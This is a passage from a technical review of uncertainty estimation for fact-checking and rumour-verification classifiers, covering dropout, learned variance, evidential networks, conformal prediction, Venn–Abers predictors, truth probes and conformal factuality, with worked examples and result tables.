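The average entropy depends on the members' own probabilities, so a network that has become overconfident in training will show little data uncertainty even for ambiguous claims. Kendall and Gal therefore have the network estimate the noise directly, by outputting a variance for each item along with the logits. During training, the method adds random noise with that variance to the logits many times, applies the softmax each time, averages the probabilities and computes log loss from the average. Nobody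 has to label any item as noisy, because the network learns the variance by minimizing this loss.

For example, suppose a network choosing between two labels has logits that favour "false" by 3, which gives "false" a probability of 95%. If the claim is true, the log loss is 3.05. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the difference between the logits lowers the averaged probability of "false" to about 80% and the loss to about 1.63. If the claim is false, the noise raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.22. The noise therefore lowers the average loss on claims of this kind if the network gets more than about 11% of them wrong. It barely increases the running time, because only the last step has to be repeated. However, a network may keep raising the variance instead of improving its predictions, a related danger that *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) attributes to work by Seitzer and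 colleagues on predicting continuous quantities.

Kendall and Gal tested whether the two estimates behave as their names suggest by training a network to label objects in road scenes. As the training set grew from a quarter of the images to half and then all of them, model uncertainty fell from 1.96 to 1.66 and then 1.36 (in thousandths), while data uncertainty showed no steady trend. On indoor scenes, which were absent from the training data, model uncertainty rose almost ninefold. Data uncertainty also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, so the two estimates were not completely separate. Kendall and Gal conclude that data uncertainty doesn't increase on unfamiliar images, but this was true only in their test of estimating distances.

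### The first test on rumours

Kochkina and Liakata (2020) applied these methods to fact-checking in *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models*. They describe their work as the first to estimate uncertainty in rumour verification, although they cite a 2019 system by Zhang and colleagues that used Bayesian deep learning to detect misinformation. They wanted to find the verdicts most likely to be wrong, so that a human fact-checker could deal with those rumours first.

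Their classifier classified Twitter conversations. It split the tree of replies under a tweet into branches, read each branch with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, and averaged the branches' class probabilities. They used three datasets. PHEME contains 2,410 conversations about nine news events, such as the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Ferguson unrest. Journalists had labelled these conversations true, false or unverified. Twitter 15 has 1,374 conversations and Twitter 16 has 735, and both add a fourth label for conversations that contain no rumour.

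The tests on PHEME were much harder. Kochkina and Liakata trained the classifier on all events but one and tested it on the event left out, then repeated this for each event. This imitates a newsroom faced with breaking news. They split each of the other two datasets into five parts of similar size with a balanced mix of labels.

They measured model uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, mostly through the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that disagree with the most common verdict. If 70 of 100 passes return "false", 20 "true" and 10 "unverified", the ratio is 0.3. For data uncertainty they used a learned variance. They then compared two ways to reject doubtful verdicts. The unsupervised method drops the conversations with the highest uncertainty on one measure. The supervised method trains a second classifier, on a reserved part of the data, to predict from all the measures whether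 a verdict is right. They tried a support vector machine and a random forest as the second classifier.

The table shows accuracy before and after rejection. For each dataset, it reports the better of the two second classifiers, and the other columns show results with the same number of conversations rejected.

| Dataset | No rejection | Supervised | Variation ratio | Softmax confidence | Learned variance |
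|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 0.671 | 0.834 | 0.836 | 0.818 | 0.662 |
| Twitter 16 | 0.755 | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.755 |
| PHEME | 0.278 | 0.399 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 0.306 |

Accuracy on Twitter 15 rose substantially, from 0.671 to 0.834, but the system rejected 504 of roughly 1,100 conversations. By these figures, it had judged almost half of the rejected conversations correctly, so fact-checkers would have received about 240 rumours unnecessarily. The supervised method did no better on Twitter 15 than the variation ratio alone, and softmax confidence, which requires only one pass, was within two points of both. The gap was similarly small on Twitter 16.

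Kochkina and Liakata's appendix weakens the case for dropout further. When they pooled all the Twitter 15 conversations and rejected half, accuracy rose to 0.821 using the variation ratio and 0.723 using softmax confidence. When they rejected half within each of the five parts separately, accuracy was 0.753 and 0.741. Most of the variation ratio's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing conversations across five separately trained networks, whereas a newsroom would normally run one system.

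On PHEME, accuracy rose from 0.278 to 0.399, but macro-F, which counts all labels equally, fell from 0.225 to 0.196. The classifier was much better at recognising true rumours than false or unverified ones, and was also less uncertain about them, so the rumours that remained after rejection were probably mostly true, which is a poor result for a system meant to catch false ones. Even before rejection, in the main experiments, which used more training data, the classifier was right on 38.5% of PHEME conversations, while always answering "true" would have been right on 44%.

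Data uncertainty looked like the best measure on PHEME in those main experiments. Rejecting the half of all conversations with the highest learned variance raised accuracy from 0.385 to 0.528. But when Kochkina and Liakata rejected the highest-variance half of each event's conversations instead, accuracy was only 0.386. This is probably because the learned variance had a different scale for each event and rejecting across all events mainly removed those on which the classifier did badly, and that doesn't help an editor who follows one event.

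The learned variance may have given weak results because of how the loss was calculated. Kendall and Gal average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, but the formula in Kochkina and Liakata's paper averages the losses of the noisy samples. Log loss is convex in the logits, so under that formula noise always increases the expected loss, even when the verdict is wrong. If their program followed the printed formula, training would have pushed the variance towards zero for every conversation, including the difficult ones, where it should be high.

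They also measured calibration, treating 1 minus each uncertainty as a confidence. The table shows the expected calibration error before and after histogram binning.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Learned variance | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 0.646 → 0.173 | 0.683 → 0.088 | 0.492 → 0.111 |
| Twitter 15 | 0.265 → 0.056 | 0.333 → 0.039 | 0.216 → 0.062 |
| Twitter 16 | 0.191 → 0.164 | 0.196 → 0.079 | 0.121 → 0.044 |

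The softmax calibration error of 0.646 on PHEME is consistent with a classifier that was about 92% confident on average and right 28% of the time. The variation ratio initially had the lowest error on every dataset, but it still needed recalibration because the share of passes that agree is not the probability that they are right. After binning, the learned variance had the lowest error on Twitter 15, but using it to reject verdicts slightly reduced accuracy. Like a constant forecast, it was well calibrated but could not separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

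Kochkina and Liakata also tracked the classifier's uncertainty as each reply arrived. It fell only weakly as information accumulated, and only in some conversations. In one conversation, the classifier correctly judged a rumour true with low uncertainty after two tweets, then changed its verdict to "false" with higher uncertainty as the discussion went on. Taking the verdict from the moment of lowest uncertainty raised accuracy on PHEME only from 0.385 to 0.395 with the variation ratio and 0.398 with the learned variance. The verdict changed in only 5–20% of conversations, which suggests that the first tweet mattered most.

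### What later detectors added

Others have since extended the approach to news articles and video. *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection* (2021) combined several models' predictions with uncertainty estimates for tweets and articles. *Detecting Fake News on Social Media* (2024) used Monte Carlo dropout to assess how reliable a detector's output was before combining it with a crowd's judgement, and noted that few fake-news studies had considered uncertainty. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) applied uncertainty estimates to detectors of synthetic faces. For language models, researchers now often sample several answers to the same question instead of switching off units.

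*Knowledge-Driven Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Reliable Fake News Detection*, by Puczyńska, Djenouri and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of uncertainty methods for fake news. It tests dropout, a deep ensemble and bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different random sample of the data. It also tests the team's own method, which removes words from the article instead of units from the network, and removes common words more often. The table gives the average calibration error on two collections of news articles.

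| Method | FakeNewsNet | ISOT |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.135 | 0.356 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.087 | 0.291 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.113 | 0.299 |
| Word dropout | 0.333 | 0.118 |

Word dropout was the worst of the four on one collection and the best on the other, so neither result is a good guide to how it would do on a third. The figures also seem unstable. For what appears to be the same combination of word dropout and ordinary dropout on FakeNewsNet, Puczyńska and colleagues list an error of 0.213 in their main comparison and 0.039 in a test of settings. They also split the articles at random, so their tests didn't involve the unseen events that made PHEME difficult. Dropout took about 0.7 seconds per article on FakeNewsNet and 2.1 seconds on the longer ISOT articles, which would be acceptable for a fact-checking desk but would take a lot of computing time on a large platform.

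### Networks that report their own evidence

Evidential networks try to avoid the repeated passes altogether. A single network returns a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ labels. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the beta distribution to more than two labels, with parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. If $S$ is their sum, then

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \text{vacuity} = \frac{K}{S}$$

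*A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) describes vacuity as uncertainty that comes from a lack of evidence. When a rumour classifier has no evidence, each of its three labels gets a probability of one third and the vacuity is 1. Evidence of 8 for "false", 1 for "true" and 0 for "unverified" gives parameters of 9, 2 and 1, so "false" gets 75% and the vacuity is 0.25. With parameters of 90, 20 and 10, "false" still gets 75%, but the vacuity is only 0.025. One pass of the classifier therefore gives both a probability and a measure of how much evidence supports it, which seems to be what Keynes's weight requires.

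Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, showed that such a network learns nothing from training examples that fall in regions where it assigns no evidence. The functions that keep evidence non-negative create these regions. The paper proposed an extra training term that largely solves the problem.

The theoretical criticism is more serious because it concerns what the evidence figure means. The training data include a label for each claim but not the correct amount of evidence, so the network has to learn that amount from the loss. One common loss averages log loss over the Dirichlet distribution. Suppose 70% of claims of some kind are false. A network that returns Beta(7,3) for them has an average loss of 0.664. Beta(70,30) has the same mean but a loss of 0.616, and the loss approaches 0.611 as the parameters grow. With the mean fixed, more evidence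 always lowers the loss, whether the 70% comes from ten training claims or ten thousand.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites general proofs that the distributions which minimize evidential losses put all their probability on a single point. Developers prevent this by adding a term that rewards spread and by stopping training early, so the remaining spread depends on the strength of that term and when training stopped. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) therefore stresses that these measures are relative, not absolute. A vacuity of 0.25 may indicate more doubt than 0.025 from the same network, but neither number measures the actual amount of evidence.

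The defence is that evidential networks often work anyway. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, call a version for continuous quantities a heuristic rather than an exact measure, but acknowledge that it has had some empirical success. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) criticises the earlier critiques as purely theoretical and says they didn't sufficiently explain how the networks behave in practice. These points allow a fact-checking team to use vacuity for ranking if it has tested the ranking on its own claims, but they don't justify displaying vacuity as the amount of evidence behind a verdict.

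### Is there a fact about which doubt is which?

A deeper dispute concerns the split between model uncertainty and data uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) helped make this distinction standard vocabulary. By definition, more data can reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty, yet it is difficult to say which data count.

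Suppose a classifier sees only the text of a rumour, and half of all rumours with similar wording are false. More examples of such texts won't help, so the doubt is data uncertainty. If the developer adds the history of the account that posted the rumour, that history may separate true rumours from false ones. But there are few examples of each type of account, so much of the doubt about the same rumour becomes model uncertainty. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) makes this point with a general example, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) adds that what is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. The distinction is still meaningful, but "data uncertainty" always refers to a particular set of inputs, and an editor who can telephone a witness has inputs that the classifier lacks.

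A second objection is that the estimates don't separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty even when the inputs are fixed. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the two terms of the entropy formula ranked images so similarly that they captured almost the same thing. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that estimates of the two kinds are about equally good at detecting unfamiliar items and equally good at predicting disagreement among human annotators. It concludes that nobody can separate the two exactly.

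*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) found that the cause is partly mathematical, because many combinations of data and model uncertainty are impossible when an ensemble has few members. Suppose four of five networks give a rumour no chance of being false and the fifth gives it a 10% chance. The formula assigns 0.094 bits to data uncertainty and 0.048 to model uncertainty, although all of the doubt comes from one dissenting network. With five networks, the two values constrain each other in this way whenever data uncertainty is below 0.2 bits, as it is for most confident verdicts.

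Larger networks make more confident predictions, so more of their verdicts fall in this region. In tests on image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million weights, model uncertainty shrank to about 20% of total uncertainty in the largest, and data uncertainty was often better at identifying unfamiliar images. Using more ensemble members reduced the problem. Larger networks were still better at detecting unfamiliar images overall, so total uncertainty remained useful even though the split between model and data uncertainty became less reliable.

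Others object to mutual information as a measure. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes that it isn't highest under complete ignorance. The newsroom example confirms this. If every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely for an account, model uncertainty is 0.28 bits. If the account is known to be right either 99% or 1% of the time, it is 0.92 bits, even though the newsroom knows more. The paper prefers a split of the variance for each label:

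$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

When half the members give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the total of 0.25 divides into 0.01 of data uncertainty and 0.24 of model uncertainty. This version avoids several formal defects, but it also gives the ignorant newsroom lower model uncertainty, 0.083. That may not be a fault in either measure. Checking one report would reveal almost everything about the 99%-or-1% account and much less about the unknown one, so the first should get the higher value when the goal is to decide what to check.

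*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and proposes abandoning the two categories. It argues that a developer should derive the measure of uncertainty from a decision and its losses. It also warns that mutual information is only an estimate of how much doubt more data would remove in the long run, and can be badly wrong. Two other papers offer evidence for keeping the categories. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) computes the two estimates in separate parts of the system, one from the variance of an ensemble and the other from learned ambiguity. Its model uncertainty was higher for wrong predictions, while its data uncertainty was nearly the same for right and wrong ones. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* likewise found two estimates from different methods that each did its own task well and were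 only weakly correlated, at 0.15.

The critics are right that the formula doesn't guarantee a meaningful split between data uncertainty and model uncertainty, but these results suggest that a system designed to separate them can do so usefully. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) sensibly proposes checking each estimate against something outside the model. For a veracity classifier, data uncertainty should be higher for claims on which fact-checkers disagree, and model uncertainty should be higher for events and topics missing from the training data. If both estimates rise together in both tests, the system has not separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

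### When every member is wrong

Disagreement among an ensemble's members reveals a mistake only if some of them avoid it. Networks trained on the same claims with the same labels have the same gaps in what they learned, so they can make the same mistakes. In the test with digits and letters, the ensemble agreed most strongly on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1, even though it had no correct answer available.

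In a worse example from the rumour experiments, Kochkina and Liakata's classifier was right on 6.2% of the conversations about the Ferguson unrest. Keeping only the half with the lowest variation ratio reduced this to 1.4%. The passes agreed most where they were wrong, so their agreement would have misled an editor. The same filter raised accuracy from 58.8% to 67.4% on the Sydney siege and from 58.9% to 65.5% on the Ottawa shooting. Kochkina and Liakata note that the mix of true, false and unverified rumours varies greatly between events, which may explain the difference. If a pattern that usually marks true rumours appears in unverified ones in a new event, every version of the network will label them true with the same confidence.

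Retrieval can cause the same failure. If five networks all judge a claim using the same page, and that page is about the wrong person, they will probably agree. Giving each network its own search results or training archive makes shared mistakes less likely but takes more resources. Adding more networks trained on the same material does little to prevent these mistakes.

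## Can confidence come with a guarantee?

A recalibrated probability is reliable only if the recalibration map has the right shape, and five networks can all make the same mistake. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, has a guarantee that holds for any classifier, even a poor one. But it returns a set of labels instead of a single verdict, and the guarantee holds only on average over many claims.

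### The algorithm

Split conformal prediction, the most commonly used version, needs a trained classifier and a separate calibration set, just as recalibration does. The developer chooses a nonconformity score, which is high when a label fits a claim badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the label, which is the first example given in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025).

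Suppose the calibration set holds $n = 99$ claims and the newsroom accepts an error rate $\alpha$ of 10%. The developer computes the score of the correct label for each claim and sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

For each new claim, the method returns every label whose score is no higher than this cut-off. If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the method keeps each label with a probability of at least 0.25. A rumour with probabilities of 0.60 for "true", 0.30 for "unverified" and 0.10 for "false" therefore gets the set {true, unverified}.

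The developer can get the same set by testing each label separately. The label "false" has a score of 0.90 for this rumour. If 3 of the 99 calibration scores are at least that high, the label's p-value is $(3+1)/100 = 0.04$, and the developer excludes the label because 0.04 is not above 0.10. Unlike the set, the p-values show how narrowly each label passed or failed.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration claims and the new claim were equally likely to arrive in any order. Breaking news often violates this assumption. If the assumption holds and no scores tie, the score of the new claim's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. It is at or below the cut-off exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. The formula uses $n + 1$ because the new claim counts as the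 hundredth.

This argument holds however good or bad the classifier is. A classifier that always gave each of three labels a probability of one third would have a score of 0.67 every time, so every set would contain all three labels. These sets would never be wrong, but they would be useless because they rule out no labels. A better classifier produces smaller sets at the same error rate.

Very good classifiers can produce sets with no labels. If the 90th smallest score were 0.35, a label would need a probability of at least 0.65, and the rumour above would get an empty set. Empty sets count as errors, so they use up part of the permitted 10%. A developer can avoid them by returning the most probable label instead, which cannot lower the share of sets that contain the right label.

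### What the 90% refers to

Write $C(X)$ for the set that the method returns for a claim $X$, and $Y$ for the correct label. The guarantee is

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guaranteed coverage is an average over new claims and over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, but a newsroom has only one calibration set. If that set contains 99 claims, coverage on later claims could plausibly be from about 83% to 95%. With 999 claims, it could plausibly be from about 88% to 92%.

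Average coverage can also hide large differences between true and false claims. Suppose 80% of claims are true and 20% are false. If the sets contain the correct label for 97.5% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, overall coverage is $0.8 \times 0.975 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.90$. This meets a 90% guarantee, but the sets miss the correct label for 40% of the false claims, which are the ones a fact-checker most wants to catch.

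Label-conditional conformal prediction fixes this by giving each label its own cut-off. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula, which compares a label's score only with the scores of calibration claims that really have that label. If 19 of the 99 calibration claims are false, the cut-off for "false" is the 18th smallest of their scores, since $(19 + 1) \times 0.9 = 18$. If that score is 0.92, "false" stays in the set whenever its probability is at least 0.08, so the rumour above, which had a 0.10 chance of being false, keeps that label too. Coverage is now at least 90% among false claims, but the sets are larger.

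Each label also needs enough examples. With eight or fewer false claims and a 10% error rate, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, so every set must include "false". With nine, the cut-off is the highest score, and coverage on later false claims could plausibly be as low as 66%.

The same method works for topics or languages if every claim belongs to exactly one group. Overlapping groups are harder to handle. According to Kaur and colleagues, one early method for them could cover far more than it needed to, while later methods adjust the cut-off for many groups at once.

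### No guarantee for one particular rumour

An editor would like the 90% to apply to the rumour in hand:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

Kaur and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk, by Lei and Wasserman, and by Barber and colleagues that no method can achieve this in a useful way from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. The calibration set almost never contains the rumour being judged, so it would look the same whether rumours exactly like that one are always true or always false. To keep the guarantee in both cases, a method must include both labels, and the same argument applies to nearly every other rumour. A method could satisfy the formula by randomly returning all the labels nine times out of ten and none otherwise, but the editor would learn nothing from it.

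Researchers have therefore looked for approximations. One adapts to the claim by scoring each label as the sum of the class probabilities from the highest down to that label. For the rumour above, "true" scores 0.60, "unverified" 0.90 and "false" 1.00. If the class probabilities were exactly right, the guarantee would hold for each claim individually when sets are built from these scores.

Kaur and colleagues studied where these sets fail when the probabilities are wrong. On image classifiers, coverage was lowest where the classifier was confident but ranked the correct label far down its list. Temperature scaling beforehand did not remove the pattern. A developer can't correct for the rank directly, because the correct label of a new item is unknown. Kaur and colleagues instead use a "trust score", the distance from the item to the nearest training example with a different label from the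 predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest example with the predicted label. If the classifier labels a rumour "false", and the rumour is 3 units from the nearest false example and 6 from the nearest example with another label, its trust score is 2. A score below 1 means that the nearest example has a different label from the predicted one.

The method aims for 90% coverage at each combination of confidence and trust. It reduced the differences in coverage on all four large image collections tested. On photographs of skin conditions, it also improved coverage across skin types without using records of patients' skin types. These results may not carry over to rumours, because a false rumour can be worded almost exactly like a true one. Distances between texts would then be little help in deciding which label to trust.

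### Two probabilities instead of one

Venn–Abers predictors, which Vovk and Ivan Petej introduced in 2012, attach a guarantee to probabilities instead of sets. They build on isotonic regression, and their basic form handles two labels, such as "false" and "not false".

The method adds a new claim to the calibration set, labelled as false, then fits the isotonic map and reads off the claim's probability of being false, $p_1$. It repeats the fit with the claim labelled as not false to get a second estimate of that probability, $p_0$. If the claims are exchangeable, the estimate computed with the correct label is perfectly calibrated. Nobody knows in advance which estimate that is, so the guarantee is most useful when the two are close.

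The pair solves the problem that isotonic regression has at the top of the scale, where five false claims were enough to produce a probability of 100%. If only 65% of the claims just below those five were false, the Venn–Abers pair for a later claim with a higher score is 83% and 100%, because adding one true claim to the five false ones gives 5/6. With 200 false claims at the top instead of five, the pair would be 99.5% and 100%. A user who needs one number can take

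$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

which gives 86% in the first case and 99.5% in the second.

The width of the pair thus shows how little calibration data there is near a score, but it isn't a confidence interval. Suppose 16 of 25 earlier rumours with the same score as the bridge rumour proved false. The pair is then 61.5% and 65.4%, as long as neighbouring scores don't force the map to merge groups, while the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 80%. The pair shows how much one more case could change the estimate, and the interval shows how far the estimate could be from the underlying rate. An editor who took the four-point gap for the whole uncertainty would be badly overconfident. The width also doesn't show whether the new rumour resembles the 25 earlier ones in anything but its score.

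### Is {true, false} an answer?

When a classifier has only two labels, the set {true, false} is always correct but rules nothing out, so it hardly seems worth the work of collecting a calibration set. The usual defense is that the set shows that the classifier doesn't know which label is right, which a single probability would have hidden.

The reply is right about some classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives every verdict 90% confidence but is wrong on 30 of the 99 calibration claims. The correct label has a score of 0.10 on 69 claims and 0.90 on 30, so the 90th smallest score is 0.90. Every label with a probability of at least 0.10 stays in the set, so every claim gets {true, false}. Readers who see both labels can tell that the verdict is uncertain, which they could not tell from "true, 90%" alone.

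But recalibration would have exposed the same fault by replacing 90% with about 70%, and 70% is more useful than {true, false}. The set also hides differences between claims. With a cut-off of 0.75, a claim with a 74% chance of being true and one with a 51% chance both get {true, false}, although an editor with time to check only one would treat them differently. If the probabilities are well calibrated, they are worth showing alongside the set.

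Sets are more informative when there are more labels. For example, {true, unverified} rules out "false", which may be all an editor needs to know. Sets are even more useful when there are millions of possible answers, as when a fact-checking system has to find evidence. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) used conformal prediction to select Wikipedia texts for checking a claim. For the claim that Michael Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon, the articles on Apollo 11, on Collins and on a 2019 film each contain enough evidence. Requiring the set to include one particular article would make it needlessly large, so the paper counts a set as correct if it includes any suitable article. Across three tasks, this improved a measure of how small the sets were by a factor of up to 4.6. The guarantee covers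 only finding the evidence, so the system can still misclassify the claim.

Uninformative sets also concentrate errors in the remaining sets. Suppose a two-label system processes 1,000 claims at a guaranteed 10% error rate, and 600 of them get {true, false}. Those 600 sets can't be wrong, so if 100 sets miss the correct label, all 100 are among the 400 with a single label. An editor who acts only on the single-label sets will find that 25% of them are wrong, even though the overall error rate is still 10%.

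Gazin and colleagues designed a correction for this, called InfoSP. It makes the sets slightly larger and reports only those that still rule out at least one label, so that on average no more than 10% of the reported sets miss the correct label. Users can also define "informative" more strictly, for example as any set that excludes "true". A newsroom that plans to act only on single-label sets needs this kind of correction, because the ordinary guarantee doesn't apply to those sets alone.

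### Statements about places that don't exist

One way to test the claim that sets expose ignorance is to give a classifier statements that nobody could know anything about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and judge whether the model represents a statement as true. They built three datasets, with 7,252 statements about the locations of cities, 6,903 about what drugs treat and 8,500 about the meanings of words. Some statements are true, some are false, and others are labelled "neither" because they are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested the probes on 16 open models from 2024, which are small by today's standards, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters.

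Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad have three objections to probes whose only labels are "true" and "false". Their main objection is that these probes put truth and falsehood at opposite ends of one scale, so a statement that the model has learned nothing about still has to be placed at one end or somewhere between. They also object that such probes treat human labels as a record of what the model has learned. We can check on a map that "Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for classifying the statement as false. Finally, most probes use only the last token, often a full stop, although the words that make a statement true or false come earlier.

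They then added conformal prediction to the two-way probes, with cut-offs calibrated on true and false statements at a 10% error rate. A statement counted as "neither" unless its prediction set contained exactly one label. In an example with Llama-3-8B, most statements about invented cities got a single confident label, when they should have counted as "neither". This did not break the guarantee, which applies only to statements exchangeable with the calibration ones. But it shows that conformal prediction can't recover doubt that is missing from the scores. If a probe gives a statement about an invented city a high score for "true", the set will be {true}, just as it would be for a real city.

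Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose an alternative, sAwMIL, which has separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither". It uses every token in the statement, learns which ones matter, and combines the three detectors' outputs into probabilities with a softmax. It also uses conformal prediction, and abstains unless the prediction set contains exactly one label.

The table gives the average Matthews correlation coefficient on each dataset, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random ones. The two-way probe is the one based on principal component analysis. The plain three-way probe uses only the last token and has no conformal step.

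| Probe | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way, with conformal sets | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Plain three-way | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| sAwMIL, without abstentions | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Most of the improvement over the two-way probe comes from adding the third label. When sAwMIL must answer every time, it does no better than the plain three-way probe, and the results in the last row are higher partly because they exclude statements on which it abstained. The comparison also puts the two-way probe at a disadvantage, because its training data contained no "neither" statements.

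sAwMIL's advantage appears when the end of the statement isn't marked. When the probes were given all the tokens instead of only the last, the plain three-way probe's score on cities ranged from 0 to 0.92 depending on the model, while sAwMIL's hardly changed. This matters in practice because running text has no marker where each claim is complete.

sAwMIL transferred unevenly to other subjects. It scored 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on drugs when trained on words, but only about 0.63 on both words and drugs when trained on cities. Leaving out abstentions raised that average to 0.82, so the probe was abstaining on many of the statements it would have got wrong. This is encouraging, but the conformal guarantee no longer applies, because statements about drugs are not exchangeable with statements about cities.

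Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the models use the patterns that the probes find. They shifted a model's internal activity along a probe's "true" direction and measured whether this changed the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random ending. It did in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset for sAwMIL, 40 for the two-way probe TTPD, and 24 for a simple two-way probe. Because TTPD did almost as well as sAwMIL, this test doesn't favour three labels over two. The directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite, which is better evidence against a single scale. By one measure, they spanned 1.93 independent directions for sAwMIL, where a single scale would give 1.

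The "neither" detector may have learned to recognise odd names rather than a model's lack of knowledge, because a program generated the invented names from letter patterns in real ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that statements containing these names may not show how models represent facts that are unknown, ambiguous or dependent on context. Their second objection also applies in part to their own probe. Its cut-offs come from labels that people assigned, so the guarantee is that the sets usually contain the human label. A model that had learned a false location for a real city would still be scored against the city's actual location.

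### Guarantees for generated text

A language model's answer may contain dozens of claims, so a set of labels for the whole answer would be little use. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed conformal factuality, which instead deletes uncertain claims until those left are probably all correct. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) describe and extend this method in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*.

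The method splits an answer into claims. For example, "Paris is the capital of France and was founded in the ..." contains two. Each claim gets an uncertainty score, computed for example from the probabilities of the words the model chose, and claims that score above a cut-off are removed. Someone also has to label every claim in the calibration answers as right or wrong. The developer then finds the lowest uncertainty score among the wrong claims in each answer. If an answer has two correct claims with scores of 0.1 and 0.3 and a wrong one with 0.6, any cut-off below 0.6 removes the wrong claim, but a cut-off of 0.2 also removes the correct claim that scored 0.3.

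With 99 calibration answers and a permitted error rate of 20%, the cut-off is the 20th smallest of these values. By the same ranking argument as before, there is an 80% chance that the first wrong claim in a new answer lies above the cut-off, so that everything left after the deletions is correct. The 80% applies to whole answers, so one answer in five may still contain at least one error. An answer also counts as correct if the method has deleted everything in it.

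A single cut-off for all subjects gives the same uneven coverage as before, so Rubashevskii and colleagues train a small network to predict, from the wording of the prompt, how high the cut-off can safely be. They divide each score by the prediction for its prompt, then use a separate set of answers to calibrate one cut-off for the divided scores. If the prediction is 0.2 for a question about a landmark and 0.4 for one about an invention, a common cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to original scores of 0.18 and 0.36. Poor predictions make coverage less even, but the overall guarantee still holds because the answers that set the final cut-off were not used to train the network.

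They tested this on 300 answers in each of eight categories. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B, with a target of 80%.

| Category | Fully correct, one cut-off | Fully correct, adaptive | Claims deleted, one cut-off | Claims deleted, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% | 79% |
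| Books | 86% | 81% | 84% | 80% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 85% | 81% |

With the adaptive method, the average distance from the target fell from 6.5 points to 0.9 for Gemma and from 3.6 to 0.9 for Mistral 7B, an older model. Calibrating each category separately reduced the distance slightly further, to 0.5 for Gemma and 0.3 for Mistral, but it requires knowing each prompt's category. The adaptive method's results also varied more between random divisions of the data, so a newsroom with one calibration set could see larger gaps than these averages.

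The adaptive method shifts deletions from one category to another without reducing them much overall. With Gemma, it deleted 80.7% of the correct claims, compared with 81.3% for the single cut-off, and left about five claims per answer. With Mistral, it deleted 82.0% of them.

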